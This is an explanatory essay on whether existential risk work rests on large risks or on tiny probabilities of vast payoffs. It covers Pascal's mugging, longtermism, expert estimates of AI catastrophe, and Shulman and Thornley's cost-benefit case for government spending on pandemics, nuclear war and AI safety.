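# The case for existential risk work: large risks versus tiny probabilities of vast payoffs

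## Two different arguments for working on catastrophic risks

Existential risk work aims to prevent human extinction and other disasters from which humanity would never recover. The people who do it study threats such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), build defences against them, and lobby governments to do the same. Critics often object that this work devotes money and careers to a minuscule chance of an enormous payoff. Many defenders reply that the chance is far from minuscule, because the disasters are probable and preventable enough that ordinary prudence justifies the effort. Other defenders accept that the chance may be minuscule but think the work is worthwhile anyway, because so much is at stake. These replies need different premises, but people on both sides of the debate often treat them as one argument.

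### The disasters in question

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. The definition includes more than extinction because some futures in which humans survive look about as bad. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the examples of a nuclear war after which a small population survives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, and a totalitarian regime whose technology lets it control the whole world permanently. Greaves also notes that extinction counts only if it comes early, since physics guarantees that humanity will end at some point. In 2022, the US Congress wrote a narrower definition into law that covers only extinction, as Pielke (2024) notes in *Global Existential Risks*.

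A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* sets the threshold at 5 billion deaths. Not every global catastrophe is an existential catastrophe, and not every existential catastrophe is a global one. A permanent dictatorship might kill few people and still be an existential catastrophe, while a plague that killed 6 billion would not be existential if the survivors eventually rebuilt, even if that took many millennia. Estimates of nuclear risk reflect this difference. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the probability of full-scale nuclear war over the next 100 years at about 5% and the probability of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000.

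### Expected value and Pascal's mugging

Much of the dispute depends on expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, illustrate it with a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. The expected value of accepting is (0.5 × $10) + (0.5 × −$1) = $4.50, against $0 for declining, so anyone who maximises expected value and cares only about the money accepts. The same calculation applies to lives. A 1-in-10 chance of saving 100 people has an expected value of 10 lives, the same as saving 10 people for certain. Halving the probability and doubling the number of people saved leaves the expected value unchanged. The formula sets no limit on how many times this can be repeated, so a gamble that will almost certainly save no one can still have an expected value of 10 lives.

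The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal described an extreme case, in which the possible payoff is infinite. In Pascal's wager, a person decides whether to commit to God without knowing whether God exists. If God exists, commitment brings infinite happiness, and every other outcome is finite. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so commitment has the higher expected value however unlikely God may be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* lists several classic objections, including that there are many possible gods, some of whom might punish the commitment that others reward. Hájek and Jackson discuss a more technical objection. Half of infinity is also infinity, so letting a coin toss decide whether to commit has the same expected value as committing outright, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either.

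Infinity causes some of this trouble, but a version of the wager works without it. In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people unless he is given five dollars. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th power, about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion levels high, each the exponent of the one below it. The stranger's number, with four arrows, is far larger still, but it takes only a few symbols to write. Formal versions of Occam's razor give a hypothesis less probability the longer its shortest description is, so a vastly larger number can make the threat only slightly less probable. Yudkowsky worried about what an AI that followed such calculations literally would do. He would not pay the mugger himself, but he admitted that he could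 not satisfactorily explain where the reasoning fails.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the case into a dialogue with smaller numbers in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal declines. He also declines a far larger sum, because he thinks the mugger is even less likely to deliver it. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal gives a 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance that the mugger has them and will keep his word. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days, so the expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days, compared with the one he would give up. Pascal can't find a flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

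The story is uncomfortable because each step seems reasonable. Giving the mugger's claim a probability of exactly zero seems dogmatic, but once Pascal names any positive probability, the mugger can raise the offer, without any evidence, until the expected value favors handing over the wallet. Hájek and Jackson add that a random passer-by also has some tiny chance of being a magician who repays generosity, so Pascal ought to offer his wallet to strangers, unless the chance that some of them would punish him for it outweighs this. The obvious remedy is to ignore very small probabilities, but people often think it sensible to give up a little for a slim chance of a great benefit, and Hájek and Jackson find that most rules for separating the sensible cases from the absurd ones create paradoxes of their own. Some philosophers have come to accept fanaticism, the view that a chance of a large enough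 good is better than any given finite good that is certain, however tiny the chance.

### The arguments in premise form

Donating to existential risk work can resemble paying the mugger in Pascal's mugging, because the cost is certain, the most likely return is nothing, and the possible payoff is vast. How closely it does depends on whether the argument for donating rests on the size of the risk or on a tiny probability of a vast payoff.

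1. The probability of a global or existential catastrophe in the coming decades is substantial.
2. Work that people can do now would lower that probability by a worthwhile amount for its cost.
3. People ought to reduce a substantial risk of an enormous harm when they can do so at reasonable cost.
4. Therefore, people ought to do this work.

Shulman and Thornley defend an argument of this kind. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate that the risk of a global catastrophe over the next 100 years is at least 17%. They argue that governments should spend much more on reducing this risk even if future generations do not matter at all.

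The small-probability argument needs a good deal more from ethics and decision theory, and a good deal less from the forecasts.

1. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, its future may contain a vast number of good lives, and it would be a great loss if those lives never came about.
2. A given piece of work has some chance, perhaps a tiny one, of making the difference between existential catastrophe and survival.
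3. The better option is the one with the higher expected value, however small the probabilities.
4. The future is so large that even a tiny chance of preserving it has a higher expected value than anything else the same resources could achieve.
5. Therefore, the work is worth doing, even if it will almost certainly change nothing.

The fourth premise relies on very large numbers. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use an estimate of 10³⁶ future lives if biological humans fill the Milky Way. A 0.01% credence in that scenario adds 10³² lives to the expected total. On those figures, a project with a one-in-a-quintillion (10⁻¹⁸) chance of preserving the future would be worth 10¹⁴ lives in expectation, more than ten thousand times the number of people now alive.

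Showing that the risk is negligible, or that nothing people do affects it, would defeat the size-of-risk argument. But the third premise of the small-probability argument is a claim about how to choose under uncertainty, so no forecast could establish or refute it.

### Four probabilities

When a critic complains that "the probability is tiny", the complaint could concern any of four quantities.

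One is the baseline risk, the probability that the catastrophe happens if nobody does more to prevent it. Shulman and Thornley's 17% is roughly this kind of figure.

The probability that the future will be vast if the catastrophe does not happen is a separate question. A person can think extinction fairly likely and a galactic civilisation very unlikely. The unlikely vast futures still account for most of the expected number of lives, as Greaves and MacAskill show. Suppose we expect 10 billion people per century for a million years. A 50% credence that there will be no future people halves the expected total, while a 1% credence in a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies it by about 100.

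For a whole programme of work, Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. That probability is small, but far higher than the mugger's.

The chance of making a difference is the probability that a given person, donation or project prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. For a single contributor, it is usually much smaller than the programme's chance of success. If results are proportional to money, a $10,000 donation towards that $1 billion has a 1 in 10 billion chance of making a difference.

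These figures span many orders of magnitude, and reassurance about one may not resolve a worry about another. People who hear AI safety research described as a Pascal's mugging often answer that AI catastrophe is quite probable. Thornley (2026) objects in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that this answer concerns the wrong quantity. In Thornley's example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in return for a passerby's wallet. The baseline risk of hell is 50%, but the offer is still a mugging because the stranger almost certainly has no influence over the coin.

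The chance of making a difference cannot exceed the baseline risk, because nobody can avert a disaster that was never going to happen. But it can be smaller than the baseline risk by any factor. A high baseline risk therefore establishes only the first premise of the size-of-risk argument. The second premise, that the work lowers the risk, still needs to be defended.

### Whose lives count is a separate question

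The border between a small probability and a Pascalian one is vague. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (Lewis, 2023) proposes one in a million as a cautious benchmark for a probability that isn't Pascalian, because people routinely guard against risks of about that size and consider it prudent. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures, although Lewis estimates that these cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Astronomers search for asteroids large enough to devastate the planet, although Lewis puts the chance of such an impact at between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Lewis thinks 1 in 10 billion may well count as Pascalian, but doesn't set an exact boundary.

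Wherever the line between large risks and tiny probabilities falls, it does not settle whose lives matter. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe longtermism roughly as the view that improving the far future should be one of today's main moral concerns. Strong longtermism, as Greaves and MacAskill describe it, holds that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. People with a person-affecting view count only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so they have much less reason to mourn the future generations that extinction would prevent. A government might also set those generations aside because its voters are alive now.

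An argument can involve a large or a tiny probability, and it can concern present or future people. Three of these four combinations have appeared already. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) gives an example of the fourth, a tiny probability of affecting future people. In it, a mugger approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks for a pint, arguing that everyday actions have a minute but real chance of affecting the future of humanity.

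| | Only people alive today count | All future people count |
|---|---|---|
| The probability is large | A government pays for vaccines and protective equipment because a pandemic could kill its own citizens (Shulman and Thornley) | A researcher thinks existential risks far likelier than a plane crash, and counts the lost future as a further reason to reduce them (Lewis) |
| The probability is tiny | Pascal gives up his wallet for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of more happy days for himself (Bostrom) | A drinker buys a stranger a pint for an infinitesimal chance of improving humanity's future (Balfour) |

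Someone who refuses to act on tiny probabilities gives up the bottom row of the table but keeps all of the top row. Lewis leaves room for this position without committing to it, arguing that the scale of the future may not be enough to justify Pascalian gambles but is enough to justify most efforts whose chances are not Pascalian. Refusing to act on tiny probabilities therefore does not require rejecting longtermism, though it may threaten the strong form. Greaves and MacAskill regard the objection to tiny probabilities as one of the most plausible ways their own argument could fail, and answer that the probabilities a whole society can affect may be large enough to avoid it.

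A longtermist who disregards remote possibilities may have to leave out the settlement of the galaxy, and with it nearly all of the 10³² expected lives. But even if humanity never leaves the Earth and lasts only about as long as a typical mammal species, Greaves and MacAskill's figures give 100 trillion future lives (10 billion people per century for 10,000 centuries).

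## The view that the risk is large enough by itself

Many people who work on existential risk would refuse to pay Pascal's mugger, and they think that comparing their work to the mugging misdescribes it. They complain that critics hear how much is at stake and assume that the probability must be tiny.

### What is wrong with Pascal's wager

Yudkowsky (2009) named this mistake in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*. He had remarked that physics might permit an infinite future, and that losing it would outweigh every finite mistake a person or a species could make. A companion asked whether this was a form of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky thought the question misidentified the wager's flaw, since a large payoff doesn't make an argument wrong. He argued instead that the wager fails because the Christian God is such a complicated hypothesis that its probability is exponentially tiny, and because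 other gods, just as improbable, might punish the same belief, so the possible gains and losses cancel.

An argument with a large payoff may have neither fault. Yudkowsky's main example was cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Supporters say that success could bring a thousand extra years of life, and listeners often reply that this is Pascal's wager. He set out the reasoning behind that reply as a chain:

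1. Cryonics has a large payoff.
2. Therefore, the argument for it works even if the probability of success is tiny.
3. Therefore, the probability is tiny.
4. Therefore, there is no point in thinking about it.

The third step does not follow from the second. An argument that would still work at a tiny probability does so because the payoff is large, and the size of the payoff is no evidence about how likely success is. Judging how likely cryonics is to work requires looking at how brains store memories and whether freezing preserves them. Yudkowsky thought that cryonics had a fair chance on such evidence, and that bad outcomes, such as waking up in a dystopia that forbids anyone to die, were too exotic to cancel the good ones.

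People still compare warnings about AI to Pascal's wager. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, Doctorow (2026) described a public discussion in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of modern deep learning. Bengio insisted several times that it would be wildly irresponsible not to take precautions, because superhuman AI might do terrible things. Doctorow thought this was Pascal's wager, and objected that nobody could ever tell when the bet was lost. He wrote that the world has spent more than $1.4 trillion on AI without producing a superhuman mind, and that enthusiasts can always ask for more. But that money went into building AI, so the objection works better against investors than against people who want safeguards.

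The comparison would be fair if Bengio argued only that a catastrophe is possible, because it is also possible that the mugger has magical powers, but not if he thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely. Doctorow does not believe that current techniques will lead to intelligence at all, so his real disagreement with Bengio is about the facts. The philosopher Richard Chappell often finds it hard to tell which kind of disagreement he is facing. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), he asks whether philosophers who dismiss AI risk are confident that it is negligible, or think people should ignore it even though it is not negligible. He considers both positions unreasonable, but they need different answers.

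### Fermi's "remote possibility"

A low estimate can also be a way of avoiding a subject. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, illustrated this with a story from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. The physicist Leo Szilard had realised that a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others, could make nuclear weapons practical. He wanted Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously, but Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard and his colleague Isidor Rabi went to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium atoms emit neutrons when they split, which might allow a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

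Yudkowsky thought the story showed that Fermi's number was too low, although it looks like a lesson in multiplying a low probability by high stakes. He argued that chain reactions were the default expectation given known physics, and that only some undiscovered fact could have ruled them out. He suspected that Fermi was trying to sound like a sober sceptic and picked a figure to end the conversation. If Fermi had foreseen Rabi's reply, he might have said one in ten thousand instead.

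This may be unfair to Fermi, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. Rhodes also quotes Fermi's collaborator Herbert Anderson, who recalled that nothing known at the time guaranteed that fission would release neutrons, so physicists had to find out by experiment. Ten per cent may have been a reasonable guess. Rabi's reply is good either way, and it is enough for the size-of-risk argument, which requires only a probability that people would take seriously if a doctor told them about it.

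Yudkowsky's larger worry was about people who correct only one of two mistakes. Suppose a physicist wrongly puts the chance of a chain reaction at one in ten thousand, but also believes in multiplying small probabilities by enormous stakes. The two errors cancel, so the physicist works on the problem. A colleague who makes the same underestimate but has learned to ignore tiny probabilities does nothing about the bomb. Yudkowsky called this being "half a rationalist" and argued that anyone who refuses to act on tiny probabilities must also stop making them up.

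He described two common ways of inventing them. One is to put a claim into an unflattering category, for instance by classing Szilard with all the people who have ever thought that the fate of the world depended on them. The other is to list every step that has to go right and multiply the probabilities, while leaving out alternative routes to the same result. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's post estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him in roughly this way:

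| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Preserving the brain, or the information in it, is enough to preserve the mind | 95% |
| Freezing preserves that information | 80% |
| A future society can recover it at reasonable cost | 30% |
| The company keeps the body frozen and somebody chooses to revive it | 20% |
| All four | about 5% |

Another reader pointed out that a person must also die in a way that leaves the brain fit for freezing, which lowers the estimate again. Adding steps to the list can only lower the product of their probabilities. The estimate rises only if somebody also thinks of ways around a failure, such as a second company that rescues the bodies when the first goes bankrupt.

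Yudkowsky tests any rule for reasoning about catastrophes by asking whether people who followed it would let the planet be destroyed if a catastrophe really were coming. Discounting every alarming claim fails this test because it means discounting true warnings too. But believing every prediction of doom would pass, so the test only catches rules that are too dismissive. Yudkowsky guards against credulity by refusing to act on tiny probabilities.

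### Why likelier projects should come first

Yudkowsky gives two reasons for that refusal. The first is that a project more likely to succeed should always be available. Suppose two projects could each secure the same future, whose value is V, one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and the other with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Their expected values are V/1,000 and V/1,000,000. The first is a thousand times better whatever V is, so nobody has to estimate how many people might live in the galaxy to choose between them. Yudkowsky thinks that with AI, advanced biotechnology and other powerful technologies on the way, some of the available work must have at least a medium-sized chance of changing the outcome. He thinks people who care about the outcome should do that work and can ignore the long shots.

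This works only if likelier projects exist and people can switch to them. An astronomer who tracks asteroids may have little to offer AI research. It also does not help someone choose between existential risk work and, say, malaria nets, because their payoffs differ. Yudkowsky agrees with the longtermists on that choice. He wrote that nobody could justify giving up even a tiny improvement in humanity's chances for efforts that do not help bring about a happy intergalactic civilisation. He therefore combines a large probability with a vast payoff. If every available project were unlikely to succeed, his first reason would not let him avoid the small-probability argument.

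His second reason is that arguing from tiny probabilities makes people insensitive to evidence. Suppose a donor believes that a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preserving the 10³² future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, which gives it an expected value of 10²⁹ lives. If new research then shows that the chance is only 1 in a trillion, the expected value falls to 10²⁰ lives. That is still more than any health charity could offer, so the donor carries on as before. People who make a surprising claim normally have to provide evidence and answer objections. When the payoff is enormous, they seem to be excused from both, since the project's expected value is still higher than the alternatives' even if the objections are mostly right.

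A defender of expected value could correctly answer that the evidence still matters when the donor compares two projects with the same payoff, but this does not help anyone who doubts that the donor should fund such projects at all. Yudkowsky considers a case Pascalian when people assign a tiny probability to a whole route to a good outcome and then use the size of the payoff to end the discussion. He does not object when one extra dollar only slightly raises the probability of success for a large effort that might well succeed.

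### A low bar for huge disasters

People who find AI catastrophe unlikely may still have reason to worry about it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defends the basic safety engineering rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher who helped run two Cambridge research centres on AI and existential risk, was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI causes today.

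His main comparison is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the rubber seals in its booster rockets, warned that the seals might fail in freezing weather. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but NASA officials objected, one saying he was "appalled", and the managers overruled their engineers. The seals failed and all seven crew members died. NASA's management later told investigators it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers for their own estimates, he got a figure of about 1 in 100 launches, a thousand times higher.

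An AI catastrophe could kill eight billion people instead of seven, so Price wants a much stricter standard. He suggests commercial aviation's serious accident rate, which he estimates at about one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. He also thinks the burden of proof should fall more heavily on people who want to dismiss the concern, because wrongly dismissing a threat to everyone alive would be worse than wrongly investigating one. Emergency rooms similarly accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

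The rule itself sets no lower limit on probability. If a 1 in 100 chance of losing seven lives was enough to justify delaying the launch, then by expected value a chance of about 1 in 100 billion of losing eight billion lives would justify the same delay. Here the rule starts to resemble Pascal's mugging. Price asks whether a rule that counts tiny probabilities would forbid almost anything, provided somebody imagines a big enough disaster. He calls this a reasonable point, and says any practical answer must rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. But he thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people actually claim are "very far from tiny". He therefore relies on credible experts giving high estimates, and has no general answer to Pascal's mugging.

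Critics of AI warnings want the argument to depend more on how likely a catastrophe is. *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (2026), a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, objects that once human extinction enters a calculation, almost any sacrifice to avoid it looks tolerable. It offers as a better example the scientists who worried in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself, and the first nuclear test went ahead in 1945.

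Yudkowsky and Price could both accept that example. The scientists investigated a remote possibility because the stakes were so high, which is what Price recommends. The people building the bomb also did the work of showing that it was safe, whereas the commentary puts the burden of evidence on those who warn about AI. The example is less useful for deciding what to do about AI today, because nobody has a comparable calculation that would settle the question.

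### One per cent is an ordinary probability

The blogger Ozy Brennan argues in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay online by May 2026, that even a very low bar wouldn't stop every new technology, because hardly any come with this kind of warning. Engineers working on electric aircraft or malaria vaccines would find it bizarre to be asked whether their invention might kill everyone on Earth. Brennan thinks the engineers who would say yes work on nuclear bombs and bioengineering, which ought to be carefully regulated anyway. A low bar is much easier to accept if it stops only a few technologies.

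Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade. They gave answers like 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody said that the chance was one in a sextillion but that the work mattered anyway because septillions of people might live in the future. Public statements fall in a similar range. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic puts it at more than 10% within a decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

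These answers show that these people are arguing from a large risk, not a tiny probability of a vast payoff, but they don't establish that the risk is that high. People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to take a job preventing one, as Brennan points out, and working alongside others who say 99% can make 50% feel moderate. Brennan's own estimate, offered reluctantly, is about 1%, partly because AI has been most effective in software and the physical world may prove much harder. Even 1% is a familiar sort of number, since about 1% of people in the United States are in jail or prison at any given time and about 1% of people have coeliac disease. Brennan thinks people can learn to reason about chances of 1 in 100 or even 1 in 10,000, but will only confuse themselves at 1 in a billion.

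A sceptic might reply that AI companies profit from making their products sound powerful. Doctorow calls worrying about intelligent AI a distraction at best and a cynical marketing ploy at worst. The profit motive may explain some of what executives say, but it doesn't explain people like Jacob Coxon well, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The L.A. Times reported that Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of downplaying how powerful their systems could become.

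A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum made a different objection to Brennan's essay. The reader argued that critics who compare strong longtermism to Pascal's wager are referring to the small probability that septillions of people will ever live, and that a 10% chance of extinction does not make that future any more likely. The objection is fair against anyone who says that existential risk should automatically outrank every other concern, and Brennan's defence does not save that claim. But the reader agreed that people should care a great deal about a 10% chance of extinction, whatever they think about longtermism.

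### The case without philosophy

In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2022) thinks that talk of the far future has obscured a simpler message about AI risk. He contrasts it with the original message of effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give more to charity and to choose the most effective causes. That original message challenged people's values. Someone who donates to an aquarium probably knows that the money would save more lives in a poor country, and prefers the aquarium anyway. The message about AI is that current research has a significant chance of causing human extinction within 20 to 40 years. This claim is very controversial, but adding that people should try hard to prevent extinction doesn't make it more controversial, because even someone who cares only about art, fish, or their own family has a reason to want to prevent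 it.

Yglesias imagines a researcher on a bed net programme who discovers a new malaria parasite that will very probably wipe out humanity within the lifetime of people now alive. The researcher would need to convince others that the parasite is real, but would not need to convert them to the worldview that led to the bed net programme.

Others make the same case with simple arithmetic. In *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021), a podcast interview, Shulman pointed out that US government agencies already spend up to $4 million to save one citizen's life, and argued that the case for the work therefore needs no elaborate philosophy about the size of the future. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he should be. In *How worried should we be about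 extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he writes that mathematicians would save more than eight million lives in expectation if they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%. That figure is 0.1% of the people alive today and excludes future generations.

Chappell's basic argument also starts from a modest number. He thinks that humanity will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later, that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. A reader of *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* objected that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the chance for any particular decade should start out very small. That would be a sensible starting point for someone who knew nothing about the present decade, but we know that AI systems are already answering mathematical questions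 that had been open for decades, as the L.A. Times noted. The 1% is only the chance that superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence had a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction by this route within five years would be 0.1%.

All of these arguments make a stronger case that the problem is serious than that more work would help. Gowers's figure of eight million lives, for example, is conditional. Yglesias acknowledged this weakness in 2022 when he replied to the forecaster Eli Lifland, who had concluded that existential risk becomes a top priority only if future people count. Yglesias wrote that ranking priorities is a little artificial, because most people soon run out of useful things to do about AI. He could write an occasional column on it, but more columns would bore his readers, whereas he could always give more money to global health. He had also never heard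 anyone claim to have a plan with a high probability of preventing extinction that needed another $75 million, and he was fairly sure that such a plan would find funding.

### If the risk proved to be tiny

People who argue from the size of the risk have to drop the argument if the risk turns out to be negligible. Brennan accepts this and says that people who study the evidence and conclude that AI will only automate software engineering should do something else with their lives. Much the same applies to the researcher in Yglesias's example, who would have no reason to keep fighting the deadly parasite if it turned out to be a laboratory error, however terrible a real one would have been.

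Yudkowsky and Price disagree about how small a risk has to be before the case for working on it fails. Yudkowsky says that anyone who plans a life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certainly doomed to fail, whereas Price would not accept a risk of human extinction above about 1 in 10 million. Their standards apply to different decisions, since a risk can be too small to build a career on and still too large for a company to impose on everyone else. Yudkowsky would also expect someone who found one threat negligible to move to a likelier one rather than leave the field.

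The fear that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere shows how the small-probability argument differs from this view. The scientists went ahead once their calculations clearly counted against ignition, although it would have been just as disastrous if it had happened. But the calculations could have contained an error. Someone who multiplied even a one-in-a-trillion chance of such an error by 10³² future lives would get an expected loss of 10²⁰ lives, and would still have a reason to call off the test.

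## What cost-benefit analysis says if only people alive today count

Governments routinely use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Their analysts estimate how many deaths the measure would prevent, put a monetary value on preventing each one, and compare the total with the cost. Shulman and Thornley apply this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They therefore have to estimate how much risk a given sum of money would remove, which most versions of the size-of-risk argument do not estimate.

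### The price of preventing a death

The value of a statistical life is the amount of money governments treat as equal in value to preventing one expected death. It is based on what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent, on average, one death among them, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million.

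Economists estimate such figures by asking people directly or by observing choices such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wage data. For 2021, the Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million and a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley start from a 17% risk of a global catastrophe over the next century, which combines Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade, which leaves an 83% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for the whole century. The catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people, and they expect the world population to stay below 9 billion until 2035, so an average person's chance of dying in it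 would be at least 5/9. On these figures, each American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then list things the US government could do about it. Against pandemics, it could develop vaccines for the most worrying families of viruses, make better protective equipment, and build a network that checks wastewater and waterways for the genetic traces of new pathogens. Against nuclear war, it could take missiles off hair-trigger alert and keep AI out of the systems that command them. It could also pay for research on AI safety and governance. The whole list would cost about $320 billion over ten years, with about $300 billion for pandemics and $10 billion each for nuclear war and AI. They round the total up to $400 billion.

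They assume the package would lower the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points and calculate the benefit to Americans as follows.

| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | about 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
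| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Share that goes to Americans already alive | 80% of $646 billion | $517 billion |

Later benefits are discounted because people prefer benefits sooner and because money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere. Seven per cent is the highest rate that the US regulatory office tells agencies to use. Shulman and Thornley also assume the least favourable timing, with the whole cost at the start of the decade and the whole benefit at the end. At a 7 per cent rate, a life saved a century from now would count for less than 1/800 of a life saved today, so this kind of analysis gives almost no weight to distant generations even when nobody has decided to exclude them.

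The last row matters to people with a person-affecting view. Some of the Americans whom the package would save in 2035 have not been born yet, but the benefit to those already alive exceeds the $400 billion cost. That benefit excludes people in other countries and anyone whom the same precautions would save from smaller disasters.

The package does less well by the standards of medicine. Health economists often value a year of healthy life at $50,000, a threshold from the mid-1990s that Shulman and Thornley think is out of date. At $100,000 a year, the benefit comes to $412 billion, just above the cost. At $50,000 it would be half that, and the package as a whole would cost more than its benefits are worth unless it cut the risk by more than Shulman and Thornley assume.

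### How much the package would have to achieve

Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion. The package costs $400 billion, so it breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points (0.1 × 400/646). If only Americans already alive are counted, it has to cut the risk by about 0.08 percentage points to break even.

The assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is the least supported figure in the calculation. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours that differ in whatever we are uncertain about. They judge that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds. They call this a low bar and say that a full defence would take more space than they have. The thought experiment makes the claim easier to understand but gives no independent reason to believe it. Shulman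 and Thornley also admit that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do.

Breaking even looks easy if their estimate of the risk is right. The package would have to remove only about 3% of a 1.85% risk, and it would be surprising if $400 billion of sensible precautions could not do that. But if the true risk were ten times smaller, the package would have to remove about a third of it. Anyone who doubts Ord's estimates therefore also has reason to doubt the 0.1-point reduction.

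Shulman and Thornley consider their figures very cautious. Their best guess is that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which makes the benefits more than 5 times the cost. If they also use the Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a life, $11.8 million, and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. Most of that improvement comes from their judgement about how effective the package is. With the higher value of life and the lower discount rate but only a 0.1-point cut, the ratio would be about 4. A 0.5-point cut would eliminate more than a quarter of all the risk from nuclear war, pandemics and AI in a single decade.

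A second argument for pandemic spending avoids guessing about unprecedented disasters. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the risk is around 1% a year, and lowering it to 0.8% would be worth 0.2% of $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year. Somebody still has to judge whether they would prevent one such pandemic in five, but people have seen and studied this kind of disaster.

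If the pandemic measures can pay for themselves this way, the remaining items need to achieve much less to be justified. On the cautious figures, $10 billion of AI safety work breaks even if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. That probability is small, but well above Lewis's cautious benchmark of one in a million.

### Ord's doubts about the sums

In an online discussion with Thornley about a version of the chapter, Ord was sympathetic to the idea that the interests of present people justify substantial government spending on existential risk, but he did not think the calculation quite showed this.

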